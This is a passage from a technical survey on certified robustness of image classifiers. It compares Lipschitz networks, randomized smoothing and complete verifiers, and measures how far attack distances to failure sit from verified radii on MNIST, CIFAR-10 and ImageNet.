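With L = 1 and a margin of 0.5, the verified radius is 0.35. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the general version, which replaces √2 with 2^(1/q), where q is the exponent of the dual norm. This factor is 2 in L∞ and 1 in L1. Once L is known, one run of the network gives the radius. If the network's answer is wrong, the same calculation shows only that the wrong answer is stable.

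Unlike the sampled estimate in CLEVER, L must be a proven upper bound. A network is a chain of layers, so the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is a valid L. The constant of a linear layer in L2 is its spectral norm, the most it can stretch any vector, and the constant of a ReLU is 1. In the two-neuron network from the earlier sections, both linear layers have a spectral norm of √2, so the margin is 2-Lipschitz. The margin at the origin is 1, which gives a radius of 1/2, the exact L2 distance. (The bound applies to the margin itself here, so the extra √2 drops out.)

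On most trained networks, the product of the layers' spectral norms is far larger than the true Lipschitz constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they change nothing, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 4 and the verified radius is a quarter of what it could be. Orthogonal matrices avoid this loss because they preserve the length of every vector. The first layer of the two-neuron network is √2 times an orthogonal matrix, which helps explain why the network's bound is exact.

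### How the layers are constrained

Brau and colleagues describe three ways to keep the weights orthogonal, or at least to keep their spectral norm at 1 or below:

- **A penalty.** Training adds a term proportional to ‖WᵀW − I‖² to the loss, which is zero only if the weight matrix W is orthogonal. The weights end up close to orthogonal, but without a strict guarantee.
- **A formula.** Training adjusts a free matrix θ, and a formula turns it into allowed weights. For example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is always orthogonal. Convolutions need more work. BRONet, from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), handles them with a Fourier transform, which splits a convolution into a separate small matrix for each frequency.
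- **A different training step.** The optimizer removes the part of the gradient that leads away from the orthogonal matrices, then moves along a curve that stays among them.

The third approach has recently scaled to networks with two billion parameters. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) proved that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves the length of its input only if it shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign. They therefore replaced learned convolutions with one-pixel shifts of some channels, and mixed the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. The network also takes the absolute value of some entries instead of using ReLU, which loses more of the signal by discarding negative values.

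The attention layers in transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) reports that standard Lipschitz networks give only vanishingly small certified radii in the L∞ norm.

A small L does not give a large certified radius if the margins are small too. Training therefore usually subtracts an offset from the correct class's score before computing the loss, so the loss becomes small only when the margin is well above the offset. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) adjusts L during training until the network's confidence matches its accuracy. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, raising the offset from 0 to 3 increased certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 from 34.5% to 63.1%, but reduced ordinary accuracy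 from 86.6% to 76.9%.

### Current results for Lipschitz networks

Certified accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly with a verified radius of at least the stated size. The table uses figures from Hu and colleagues to compare BRONet with LipNeXt, which has the best results so far.

| Data | Network | Parameters | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 | At 1 |
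|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% | – |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – | – |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, trained for small radii | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – | – |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, trained for radius 1 | 2 billion | 41.0% | – | – | – | 22.4% |

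Every network except the two LipNeXt networks for ImageNet was trained on additional computer-generated images. The larger networks improve ordinary accuracy more than certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt gains 5.5 points on unchanged images but only 1.3 points of certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255. The progress is clearer on ImageNet at a radius of 1, where the best earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison had a certified accuracy of 14.2%.

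These radii are small. An L2 change of 36/255, or 0.14, can alter one colour value by 36 grey levels, but spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, it alters each value by only 0.65 of a grey level. On a 224 × 224 colour image, even an L2 change of 1 alters each value by about 0.66 of a grey level when spread equally.

### When a Lipschitz certificate is wrong

An underestimate of L makes every radius too large. Many programs compute spectral norms by the power method, which approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives an invalid bound. Brau and colleagues recommend methods that approach it from above. They also describe a flawed certifier that reported 98.42% of MNIST test images as robust at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded on too many images for this to be true. The original code for the layers in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz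 Neural Networks* (2023) added 0.000001 to a denominator to avoid division by zero, which meant the layers were no longer 1-Lipschitz. An erratum gives corrected results.

As with complete verifiers, rounding in the deployed network can break the guarantee. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found counterexamples to certificates issued by a formally verified program, even though the program itself used exact arithmetic. Someone who controls the weights can exploit the rounding to obtain false certificates for ordinary test images at standard radii. LipNeXt trains in 16-bit arithmetic and approximates the matrix exponential, so a strict certificate would need to account for any deviation from orthogonality.

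### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with any base classifier f, however large. It defines a new classifier g whose answer is the class that f most often gives when Gaussian noise is added to the image:

g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P(f(x + η) = c), where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, derived the best radius that the class probabilities alone can guarantee. For two classes, the argument has four steps:

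1. Let p be the probability that f gives the correct class under noise centred on x, and suppose p is above 1/2.
2. Move the centre by δ and consider every base classifier with the same p. The worst one is correct only on the noisy images that the move makes relatively less likely. How much less likely depends only on an image's position along δ, so this classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.
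3. For the noise to land on the correct side with probability p, this boundary must be at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33.
4. The correct class keeps its majority until the centre reaches the boundary.

The smoothed classifier's distance to failure is therefore at least

r₂(x) ≥ σΦ⁻¹(p)

With more than two classes, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the correct class and the runner-up. Since p_B is at most 1 − p_A, the simpler formula with p = p_A remains valid. Brau and colleagues point out that this is also a Lipschitz bound, because Φ⁻¹ of a class's smoothed probability is 1/σ-Lipschitz in the image.

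If f has a failure very close to x, smoothing leaves it in f. The smoothed classifier g averages over a much larger area, so a small region of errors has little effect on g.

### Confidence, abstentions and the sampling cap

No one can compute p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their procedure draws 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the top class, then draws 100,000 fresh copies to compute a lower confidence bound on p. If the bound is 1/2 or less, the procedure abstains from giving a radius. With the usual setting α = 0.001, the chance of returning a radius that is too large is at most 0.1% per image, or up to ten such radii on average over 10,000 images.

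Suppose σ is 0.5 and f labels 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies "truck", the correct class. The lower bound on p is 0.989, Φ⁻¹(0.989) is 2.29, and the radius is 0.5 × 2.29 = 1.145. If f instead labels 990 of 1,000 copies correctly, the lower bound falls to 0.976 and the radius to 0.99.

Even if all n copies get the same label, the lower bound on p is α^(1/n), which is less than 1. For 100,000 copies this is 0.99993, which caps the radius at 3.81σ, or 1.91 in the example. A million copies raise the cap only to 2.17, so ten times the computation adds 14%. The cap makes certified accuracy drop abruptly. In MNIST tests with σ = 0.25 in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), one method certified 96.9% of images at a radius of 0.75, but no method certified any at 1.00. A larger σ raises the cap but makes the noisy images harder to classify.

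Everyday predictions can use fewer copies, but this leads to more abstentions. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can also force abstentions inside the verified radius, because the correct class may have only a bare majority near its edge.

### Current results for smoothing

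In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of 500 ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, using a smoothed classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 67%, and 37% at a radius of 1, using one with an ordinary accuracy of 57%. These results still exceed those of the best Lipschitz networks, such as LipNeXt, which certifies 41.2% at 0.14 and 22.4% at 1. But LipNeXt computes its radii without random sampling, in one run of the network per image, while smoothing took 100,000 runs, or 110 seconds, per image on the hardware of the time.

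The base classifier in 2019 had to learn from noisy images. Newer systems first remove most of the noise with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into images, and then use an existing classifier. The classifier used in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) has 88.6% accuracy on clean ImageNet images without smoothing. This is far above the accuracy of the 2019 smoothed classifiers, but it is not a certified accuracy.

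### Both bounds must concern the same classifier

A verified radius and an attack distance bracket the distance to failure only if they are for the same classifier. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network, ResNet-56, has a margin of 10.2 but a failure only about 0.07 away, while a 1-Lipschitz network has a verified radius of 0.24. Both distances are correct for their own networks, but pairing them would put the lower bound above the upper bound and give an impossible gap ratio of 0.3.

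The same mistake is easy to make with smoothing, because the smoothed classifier g is built from the base classifier f. An attack on f gives no upper bound for g. Cohen and colleagues plot the certified accuracy of smoothed classifiers alongside the accuracy of an undefended network under DeepFool. The comparison shows how much smoothing helps, but the two curves are not lower and upper bounds for the same classifier.

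A program that votes with a finite number of copies can give different answers from g, so it is yet another classifier. In *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) attacked such programs using only their outputs. They found that the settings that give large certified radii are very different from those that stop attacks while preserving accuracy.

Some studies attack the certified classifier itself. Chiron and colleagues report certified accuracy and accuracy under attack for the same Lipschitz networks, but at different radii. Their network with L = 128 has a certified accuracy of 0.8% at 36/255 and an accuracy of 32.8% under AutoAttack at 0.5. An image that survives the attack at 0.5 also has no known failure at the smaller radius of 36/255, so the gap between the two accuracies at 36/255 is at least 32 points. With L = 128, certification at that radius requires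 a margin of 25.6, which few images reach.

In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran minimum-norm attacks on smoothed classifiers g for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their own attack uses the verified radii to guide the search. While the image is still correctly classified, each step goes beyond the current verified radius, since no failure can lie within it. After an error, the verified radius around the misclassified image shows how far the attack can safely move back towards the original. This reduced the median attack distance by more than 10% compared with other attacks. Like the verified radius, the attack relies on estimates of g from noisy copies of the image, so it counts an error only when the confidence bounds separate the new class from the runner-up. The lower and upper bounds therefore both hold only at a stated confidence level.

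Part of the remaining gap comes from the smoothing formula, which uses only the class probabilities. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) derives a radius that also uses the base network's Lipschitz constant. The worst case in Cohen and colleagues' proof has an abrupt, flat boundary, which is impossible if the base network's output cannot change quickly.

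## How wide the gap is on measured classifiers

When the attack's upper bound for an image is far above the verified lower bound, the attack may have missed a closer failure, the verified bound may be too low, or both. Telling which requires the exact distance to the nearest failure, which solvers can compute only for small networks. For larger networks, researchers have measured the gap between the bounds or compared accuracy under attack with verified accuracy.

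### Attack distances compared with exact ones

*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) made an early comparison of this kind. It took ten MNIST images and aimed the Carlini-Wagner attack at each of the nine wrong labels, which gave 90 cases for each network and norm. The complete verifier Reluplex then searched for the smallest change that would produce the same wrong label. Reluplex timed out on some cases, so the paper gives one average for the cases it finished and another for all 90. Reluplex was too slow for much larger studies. Tjeng and colleagues later found that their solver, MIPVerify, was 100 to 1,000 times faster for the L∞ norm.

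Marro and Lombardi used MIPVerify for a much larger comparison, also in L∞. They sampled about 2,300 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each dataset they trained nine small networks, with between 2,000 and 80,000 parameters, by combining three designs with three training methods: ordinary training, training on adversarial examples, and a form of adversarial training that makes verification easier. They searched for failures near every image with seven attacks, including PGD, DeepFool, the Carlini-Wagner attack and random noise, and took the smallest distance that any of them found as the attack distance. They then used MIPVerify to look for the exact distance. The whole project took about 45,000 processor-core hours.

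| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Images left after removing solver crashes | 2,241 | 2,269 |
| Share of these dropped because the solver did not reach an exact answer | 12% | 16% |
| Ordinary accuracy of the networks | 84% to 96% | 32% to 56% |
| Mean overestimate, slow attack settings | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| Mean overestimate, fast attack settings | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| Images with an overestimate below one grey level, slow settings | 80% | 98% |
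| R², slow settings | 0.992 | 0.997 |
| R², fast settings | 0.990 | 0.998 |

Each overestimate is the percentage by which the mean attack distance exceeds the mean exact distance. On MNIST with the slow settings, it was 4.1%, a gap ratio of 1.04. The overestimate varied between networks, with a standard deviation of about two percentage points on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10. Extra computing time made little difference, and the fast settings needed only about eight hours on a desktop computer.

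The share of images within one grey level is less informative than it looks, because an image whose true distance is half a grey level still counts if its attack distance is almost three times as large.

Marro and Lombardi care more about how consistent the overestimate is than how large it is, because they want to use attacks as a defence. Their method, Counter-Attack, runs an attack on every image the classifier receives and flags the image if the attack finds a different label within a radius ε. Suppose someone shifts a picture of a cat by less than ε so that the classifier calls it a dog. The original picture has a different label and lies within ε of the shifted one, so an exact attack on the shifted picture always finds a label change and the method flags the picture. An inexact attack might miss that change. But if attack distances were always 10% too large, dividing them by 1.1 would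 give the exact distances.

To measure consistency, they fitted a straight line relating the two distances. R² is the share of the variance that the line explains. Even an R² of 0.992 leaves errors whose standard deviation is 9% of that of the distances. Bosman and colleagues measured five MNIST networks and found that the standard deviation of the verified radii was between 0.4 and 0.7 times their mean. With that spread, a typical error after correction would be about 4% to 7% of the mean distance. This is small for an average image, but for an image whose distance is a tenth of the mean, it could be half the distance.

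Three attacks from the pool were enough to give an R² of 0.988 on MNIST: the Carlini-Wagner attack, a boundary-following attack by Brendel and colleagues, and the basic iterative method, which is PGD without the random start. On CIFAR-10 the same three gave 0.993 with the fast settings but only 0.935 with the slow ones, so a longer search does not always make the result more predictable. Leaving out random noise and the single-step attack made almost no difference. The pool contained none of the newer minimum-norm attacks, such as FMN and ALMA, which might have reduced the overestimates further.

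Marro and Lombardi published the failures found by the attacks and the solver as a dataset, UG100. Developers can use it to compare the distances a new attack finds with exact distances, whereas the Attack Optimality Index compares them only with those of the best attacks in a pool.

### Verified radii compared with exact distances

Exact distances also show how loose a relaxation is. Tjeng and colleagues compared the exact distances of MNIST images with lower bounds from Fast-Lin, Fast-Lip and two linear-programming methods. The best lower bound was well below the exact distance on every network, and the gap was larger on deeper networks. The networks were small, so size alone does not explain the looseness.

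An image's gap ratio is the attack distance divided by the exact distance, multiplied by the exact distance divided by the verified radius. For the best layer-by-layer relaxation, Salman and colleagues found ratios of mean attack distance to mean verified radius between 1.5 and 5 on MNIST networks without provable training. One of their networks had a ratio of 2.8. If the attacks overestimated its distances by 4%, as on Marro and Lombardi's MNIST networks, a perfect attack would lower the ratio only to 2.7, so nearly all of the gap would come from the relaxation.

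### Brackets from a complete verifier

A complete verifier has no such slack once it finishes, so its brackets are wide only where tests time out or crash. Bosman and colleagues measured how often this happens, using the grid of L∞ radii and one-hour limit per test described earlier. The upper end of each bracket is the smallest grid radius at which the verifier found a counterexample, so a separate minimum-norm attack might still lower it.

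On the 12 fully connected MNIST networks with ordinary training, 2.6% of the brackets contained an unfinished test, and most brackets were one grid step (0.002) wide. The mean verified radius on test images ranged from 0.027 to 0.068 across the networks, so the upper ends were only about 3% to 7% above the lower ends on average.

The brackets were much wider on other networks. The next table shows some results for test images. Bosman and colleagues used alpha-beta-CROWN on graphics processors for all of these networks except the fully connected MNIST one. The grid step was 0.002 on MNIST and 0.0039 (one grey level) on CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs. The last column is the mean upper end divided by the mean verified radius. This ratio is approximate because the published means have only three decimals, and it can differ from the average of the individual gap ratios.

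| Network | Training | Brackets with an unfinished test | Images with no finished test | Mean verified radius | Average gap | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 3,000 neurons | ordinary | 19% | 0% | 0.073 | 0.003 | 1.04 |
| same | adversarial | 31% | 0% | 0.290 | 0.003 | 1.01 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 8,000 neurons | ordinary | 78% | 0% | 0.127 | 0.016 | 1.1 |
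| same | adversarial, radius 0.1 | 99% | 0% | 0.133 | 0.053 | 1.4 |
| same | adversarial, radius 0.3 | 100% | 0% | 0.288 | 0.036 | 1.1 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected, 6,000 neurons | ordinary | 63% | 0% | 0.007 | 0.010 | 2.4 |
| same | adversarial | 85% | 0% | 0.015 | 0.029 | 2.9 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional, 221,000 neurons | ordinary | 85% | 0% | generally 0 | 0.016 | infinite |
| same | adversarial | 100% | 0% | generally 0 | 0.048 | infinite |
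| CIFAR-10, fully connected, 6,000 neurons | ordinary | 44% | 30% | 0.002 | 0.008 | about 5 |
| same | adversarial | 30% | 62% | 0.006 | 0.023 | about 5 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 62,000 neurons | ordinary | 39% | 22% | 0.000 | 0.007 | very large |
| same | adversarial | 51% | 47% | 0.010 | 0.046 | 5.6 |

The absolute gap and the gap ratio can rank two networks in opposite order. The widest average gap, 0.053, is more than 13 grey levels, but the network is an MNIST one with a mean verified radius of 0.133, so the ratio is 1.4. The fully connected CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training has an average gap of two grey levels but a ratio of about 5, because its verified radii are very small.

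Adversarial training usually makes verification slower, but it also moves failures farther from the inputs. On a small MNIST network with 512 neurons, it raised the number of time-outs from 3 to 178 and the mean verified radius from 0.031 to 0.268. The average gap grew only from 0.002 to 0.003, so the ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound fell from 1.06 to 1.01. On the larger MNIST network with 8,000 neurons, adversarial training at a radius of 0.1 left the mean verified radius almost unchanged but more than tripled the average gap.

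The average gaps leave out images for which no test finished. On the fully connected CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training, this was 62% of the images, so the average covers only 18. The omitted images have a verified radius of zero and no upper bound from the tests. Bosman and colleagues therefore excluded the CIFAR-10 networks from their further analysis.

A verified radius of zero can have several causes, one of which is a coarse grid of tested radii. On a CIFAR-10 residual network with ordinary training, the mean verified radius was 0.000 and the average gap was 0.004, or about one grey level. For most of these images, the verifier evidently found a failure within one grey level, the smallest positive radius it tested. A finer grid might have given a positive verified radius and a finite ratio.

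On the convolutional traffic sign networks, the zeros come from crashes. Bosman and colleagues tested two designs, each trained in three ways. No test timed out, but 6,852 ended in an error, and the search took less than seven minutes per image on average. The tests on the CIFAR-10 networks also produced far more errors (over 45,000) than time-outs (871). Some errors occurred because the graphics cards, which had 11 GB of memory each, ran out of memory, so better hardware or software might narrow these brackets. The time limit was the obstacle on the fully connected traffic sign networks, where there were 3,648 time-outs and no errors.

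The adversarially trained convolutional network in the table classified 45.8% of test images correctly under a PGD attack at 8/255, but the verifier proved almost none of the images robust at that radius. The network's true robust accuracy there could be anywhere from near zero to 45.8%.

### Accuracy under attack and verified accuracy

Most studies of larger networks report accuracies at one radius instead of distances. If the accuracy under attack and the verified accuracy are for the same network, images and radius, their difference is the share of images whose bracket contains that radius. It does not measure how wide the brackets are. At a radius of 8/255, or 8 grey levels, an image with a bracket from 7.9 to 8.1 grey levels counts as much as one with a bracket from 1 to 30, and an image with a bracket from 1 to 7 does not count.

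Melis and colleagues report both figures for networks trained to be verifiable, using AutoAttack as the attack and alpha-beta-CROWN as the verifier. They compared AD-CERT with two other ways of using an adversarially trained teacher. RSLAD-CERT adds a term that matches the student's and teacher's probabilities on unchanged images. CC-DIST, from another researcher, matches their internal features instead.

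| Data and L∞ radius | Method | Accuracy under attack | Verified accuracy | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 68.4% | 65.2% | 3.2 |
| | RSLAD-CERT | 68.3% | 64.4% | 3.9 |
| | CC-DIST | 70.0% | 59.8% | 10.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 36.5% | 35.6% | 0.9 |
| | RSLAD-CERT | 36.5% | 35.2% | 1.3 |
| | CC-DIST | 35.7% | 34.6% | 1.1 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 30.7% | 27.7% | 3.0 |
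| | RSLAD-CERT | 30.9% | 27.1% | 3.8 |
| | CC-DIST | 32.7% | 23.6% | 9.1 |

At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, CC-DIST has the highest accuracy under attack and the lowest verified accuracy. Its true robust accuracy is between 59.8% and 70.0%, and AD-CERT's is between 65.2% and 68.4%. Since the first range contains the second, either network could be more robust, but AD-CERT is better for someone who needs a proof because its verified accuracy is higher.

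The gap can almost disappear on easier tasks. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, an AD-CERT network had 98.55% accuracy under attack and 98.53% verified accuracy.

The gap looks much larger when the best accuracy under attack and the best verified accuracy come from different networks. Among the 20 CIFAR-10 models that Scionis and colleagues tested in July 2026, the highest accuracy under AutoAttack at an L∞ radius of 8/255 was 67.8%. The highest verified accuracy at that radius in Melis and colleagues' comparison is 40.4%, for SortNet, a specialized 1-Lipschitz network. In L2, the best of the 20 models kept 77.1% accuracy under attack at a radius of 0.5. LipNeXt, the largest of the Lipschitz networks in the previous section, has a certified accuracy of 55.8% at a radius of 0.42. The attacked model's accuracy at 0.42 must be at least 77.1%, because the radius is smaller, so the difference there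 is at least 21 points.

These differences of 27 and 21 points each compare an upper bound for one network with a lower bound for another, so neither is the gap for a single network. Part of each difference could remain even if someone computed every distance exactly.

On ImageNet, the available attack and certification figures use different radii. The best of Scionis and colleagues' ten ImageNet models keeps 31.3% accuracy under attack at an L2 radius of 3, while LipNeXt has 22.4% certified accuracy at a radius of 1. In L∞, two models keep about 54% accuracy under attack at 4/255, but general verifiers can rarely prove anything about networks of this size. The typical gap ratio for ordinary ImageNet-scale classifiers is therefore unknown.

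### How much of the gap comes from attacks

Attacks were nearly exact on Marro and Lombardi's networks, but they may be less exact on larger ones, so this result doesn't show that the gap there is nearly all verifier slack. Marro and Lombardi's networks were small, none had a defence that hides its gradients, and the comparison covered only images that the solver finished. They warn that their results might not carry over to other data or to defended models.

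Excluding the images that the solver didn't finish is probably the least serious problem. Images that take a solver longest may also be unusually hard for attacks, so the true average overestimate could be higher than the published one. But only 12% to 16% of the images were excluded. If their distances were similar to the others', attacks would have to overestimate them by about 50% to raise the overall average to 10%. The excluded images could still include a few with very large overestimates.

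Size matters more, because many robust image classifiers have hundreds or thousands of times as many parameters as the networks in UG100, and no one has exact distances for them. The best available check is whether a different set of attacks finds closer failures. Scionis and colleagues' published figures allow this check on the 13 models that they did not use to select their ensembles. In L2, measured accuracy was lower under their largest ensemble than under AutoAttack, by an average of 0.7 percentage points on the eight CIFAR-10 models and 2.9 points on the five ImageNet models. AutoAttack, long the standard test, therefore missed more failures on the larger images, and the ensemble may have missed others.

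In L∞, the norm Marro and Lombardi used, AutoAttack and the ensembles gave almost the same accuracies even on ImageNet. This agreement is weak evidence against large overestimates in that norm, because gradient attacks can all miss the same failures.

Hidden gradients can invalidate the argument completely, as with defensive distillation. Marro and Lombardi's pool would offer limited protection against this, since six of its seven attacks rely on gradients and the seventh only adds random noise.

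There is also direct evidence that attacks can cause a substantial part of the gap, at least on networks trained for provable robustness. Lee and Chandrakasan compared the verified accuracies of four such networks with their accuracies under two versions of PGD, one of which corrects for losses close to zero and for bends in the networks' functions.

| Data and L∞ radius | Verified accuracy | Accuracy under standard PGD | Accuracy under corrected PGD |
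|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.4 | 52.4% (exact) | 55.0% | 54.1% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 75.8% | 79.0% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 49.8% | 51.8% | 51.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 22.4% | 23.5% | 22.9% |

On the first network, a mixed-integer solver found the exact robust accuracy, so the whole difference comes from failures that the attack missed. Even the corrected attack missed nearby failures for 1.7% of the test images. On the other three networks, part of the difference may come from images that the solver did not resolve, but the corrections alone removed between 30% and 58% of the difference.

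These results are compatible with the small overestimates in UG100. If attack distances are 4% too large, an attack at radius 0.4 misses images whose true distances are between about 0.385 and 0.4. If 1.7% of the images fell in that range, the attack would overstate accuracy by 1.7 points. So when the verifier is almost exact, a small error in distance can account for much of the difference in accuracy.

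The attack and the verifier contribute to the gap in different proportions for networks trained only on adversarial examples. On the small network where Salman and colleagues compared their best relaxation with a mixed-integer solver, at least 27% of the images were safe but the relaxation could not verify them. Exact distances are not available for the larger traffic sign and CIFAR-10 networks in Bosman and colleagues' study, so it is unknown how much of the gap comes from the attack and how much from the verifier. Verifier slack is more likely to be the main cause there, given the crashes and time-outs, but the attack's share could still be well above 4%.

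### Error bounds for attack distances

A guaranteed bound on how much an attack overestimates the exact distance to failure is equivalent to a verified radius. If an attack finds a failure at distance s and a proof shows that the overestimate is less than e, then no failure lies within s − e of the image. The guarantee is therefore as hard to obtain as any other lower bound. Checking the area around the failure the attack found is not enough, because the nearest failure may be in a different direction.

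*A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) derives a guarantee of this kind by covering the region around the image with a grid. Neighbouring grid images differ by τ in one pixel value. If D is the size of a change of τ in every pixel value, measured in the chosen norm, then every image in the region lies within D/2 of some grid image.

Suppose the class scores are Lipschitz, and let h_c be the constant for class c. If a grid image has class c and its score exceeds that of class c′ by a margin g, a change of size D/2 can reduce this margin by at most (h_c + h_c′)D/2. The class therefore stays the same throughout the small ball around the grid image if

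D ≤ 2g / (h_c + h_c′) for every other class c′

where g is the smallest of the margins. If this condition holds at every grid image in the region, the grid cannot miss a failure by more than D/2. With s now standing for the distance to the nearest misclassified grid image, the distance to failure r(x) satisfies

s − D/2 ≤ r(x) ≤ s

In L∞ with a step of one grey level, D is also one grey level, so if the nearest misclassified grid image is 4 grey levels away, the true distance is between 3.5 and 4. The guarantee is much weaker in other norms. On CIFAR-10, the same step gives an uncertainty of 0.11 in L2, almost as large as the radius of 0.14 at which papers often compare Lipschitz networks.

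The condition on the margins is hard to meet near the decision boundary. Suppose the margin along some line is 3.3 − t, where t is the distance in grey levels, and the Lipschitz constants add up to 1. At t = 3 the classifier is still correct, but the margin is only 0.3, so the condition requires D to be at most 0.6, but D is 1. The condition fails, as it should. The nearest misclassified grid image on this line is at 4, and the true distance of 3.3 is outside the range from 3.5 to 4. A finer grid has smaller cells, but it may also place a grid image even closer to the boundary.

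The theorem also assumes that s belongs to the nearest misclassified grid image. An attack can find a misclassified grid image without showing that it is the nearest. A CIFAR-10 image can have more than 10^2,500 grid images within 3 grey levels of it, which is too many to search exhaustively. The theorem bounds the error from considering only grid images, but not the additional error from searching them incompletely.

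A statistical correction takes less computation. It uses exact distances for a sample of images to measure how much the attacks overestimate them. Marro and Lombardi suggest either a fitted line or fitted quantiles for this. If the attack distance was at most 1.1 times the exact distance for 99% of the sample, dividing new attack distances by 1.1 should give a valid lower bound for about 99% of similar images on the same network. This correction does not turn any individual attack distance into a verified radius. It also requires exact distances for a representative sample, which rules out the large networks where it would be most useful.

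## How distances to failure are distributed over inputs

Two classifiers can have the same mean distance to failure but very different numbers of images close to failure. Judging how small changes can affect a classifier therefore requires the distribution of its distances, especially the lower end.

### Typical distances

The table gives L∞ distances in grey levels and L2 distances on the scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The verified radii are means over correctly classified images with at least one finished test. Few studies publish medians, but accuracy under attack gives a bound on the median. If more than half of all images are still classified correctly under an attack at some radius, the median attack distance is above that radius.

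| Data and training | Verified radius, L∞ | Attack distance, L∞ | Attack distance, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | mean 7 to 17 (fully connected), 32 to 35 (convolutional) | median below 51 (convolutional) | mean 1.76 over the wrong classes |
| MNIST, adversarial | mean 68 to 74 (three networks trained at a radius of 0.3), 34 to 57 (five others) | median above 76 (the same three), below 77 (the five others) | median 1.23 |
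| CIFAR-10, ordinary | mean 0 to 0.5 | median below 4 | mean 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | mean 1.5 to 9 | median between 4 and 8 for a ResNet-18, above 8 for 11 of 12 stronger models | median above 0.5 for 17 of 20 models |
| ImageNet, adversarial | – | median above 4 for 4 of 10 models, below 4 for 6 | median below 3 for all 10 |

The L∞ figures and the L2 limits of 0.5 and 3 come from Bosman and colleagues and Scionis and colleagues. Neither group tested ordinary ImageNet networks. The L2 median of 1.23 comes from the FMN attack, and the two L2 means come from the Carlini-Wagner attack.

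Of these limits on the median attack distance, only the upper ones also hold for the true median distance to failure. Verified radii give lower limits on the true median. For example, LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of CIFAR-10 images at an L2 radius of 0.42, so its true median is at least 0.42.

Distances also vary widely between inputs to the same network. On five fully connected MNIST networks, the standard deviation of the verified radii was between 4 and 10 grey levels. Across all 12 such networks, each network's smallest verified radius on test images was between 0.3 and 3 grey levels, although the means were 7 to 17.

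### Log-normal or normal

Bosman and colleagues fitted log-normal curves to the verified radii of up to 100 correctly classified images per network. A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm follows a normal distribution. Log-normal values are always positive, and a few are much larger than the rest. They checked each fit with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest vertical gap between the cumulative curve of the data and the fitted one. With 100 images, the standard test rejects a fit at the 5% level if this gap exceeds 13.6 percentage points. The test did not reject the fit for 11 of the 12 fully connected MNIST networks with ordinary training.

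The fit often failed on other networks. On test images, the test rejected it for seven of eight MNIST networks trained for robustness and for two convolutional networks with ordinary training. Adversarial training seems to produce a long tail on the left instead of the right. One network trained at a radius of 0.3 had a mean verified radius of 0.290 and a minimum of 0.007. Of the images it classified correctly, 81% survived a PGD attack at 0.3. Most images were apparently far from failure, and a few fragile ones lowered the mean.

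The distances also have an upper limit. A uniform mid-grey image is within an L∞ distance of 0.5 of every image, so whatever label the network gives it, every image of another class has a distance to failure of at most 0.5.

In *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) instead described the radii as close to normal. They used an incomplete verifier on 100 correctly classified images for each of 34 networks, most of them for MNIST. They reported that 25 networks passed a normality test, but 12 of the p-values they list are below their cut-off of 0.05, so only 22 networks passed.

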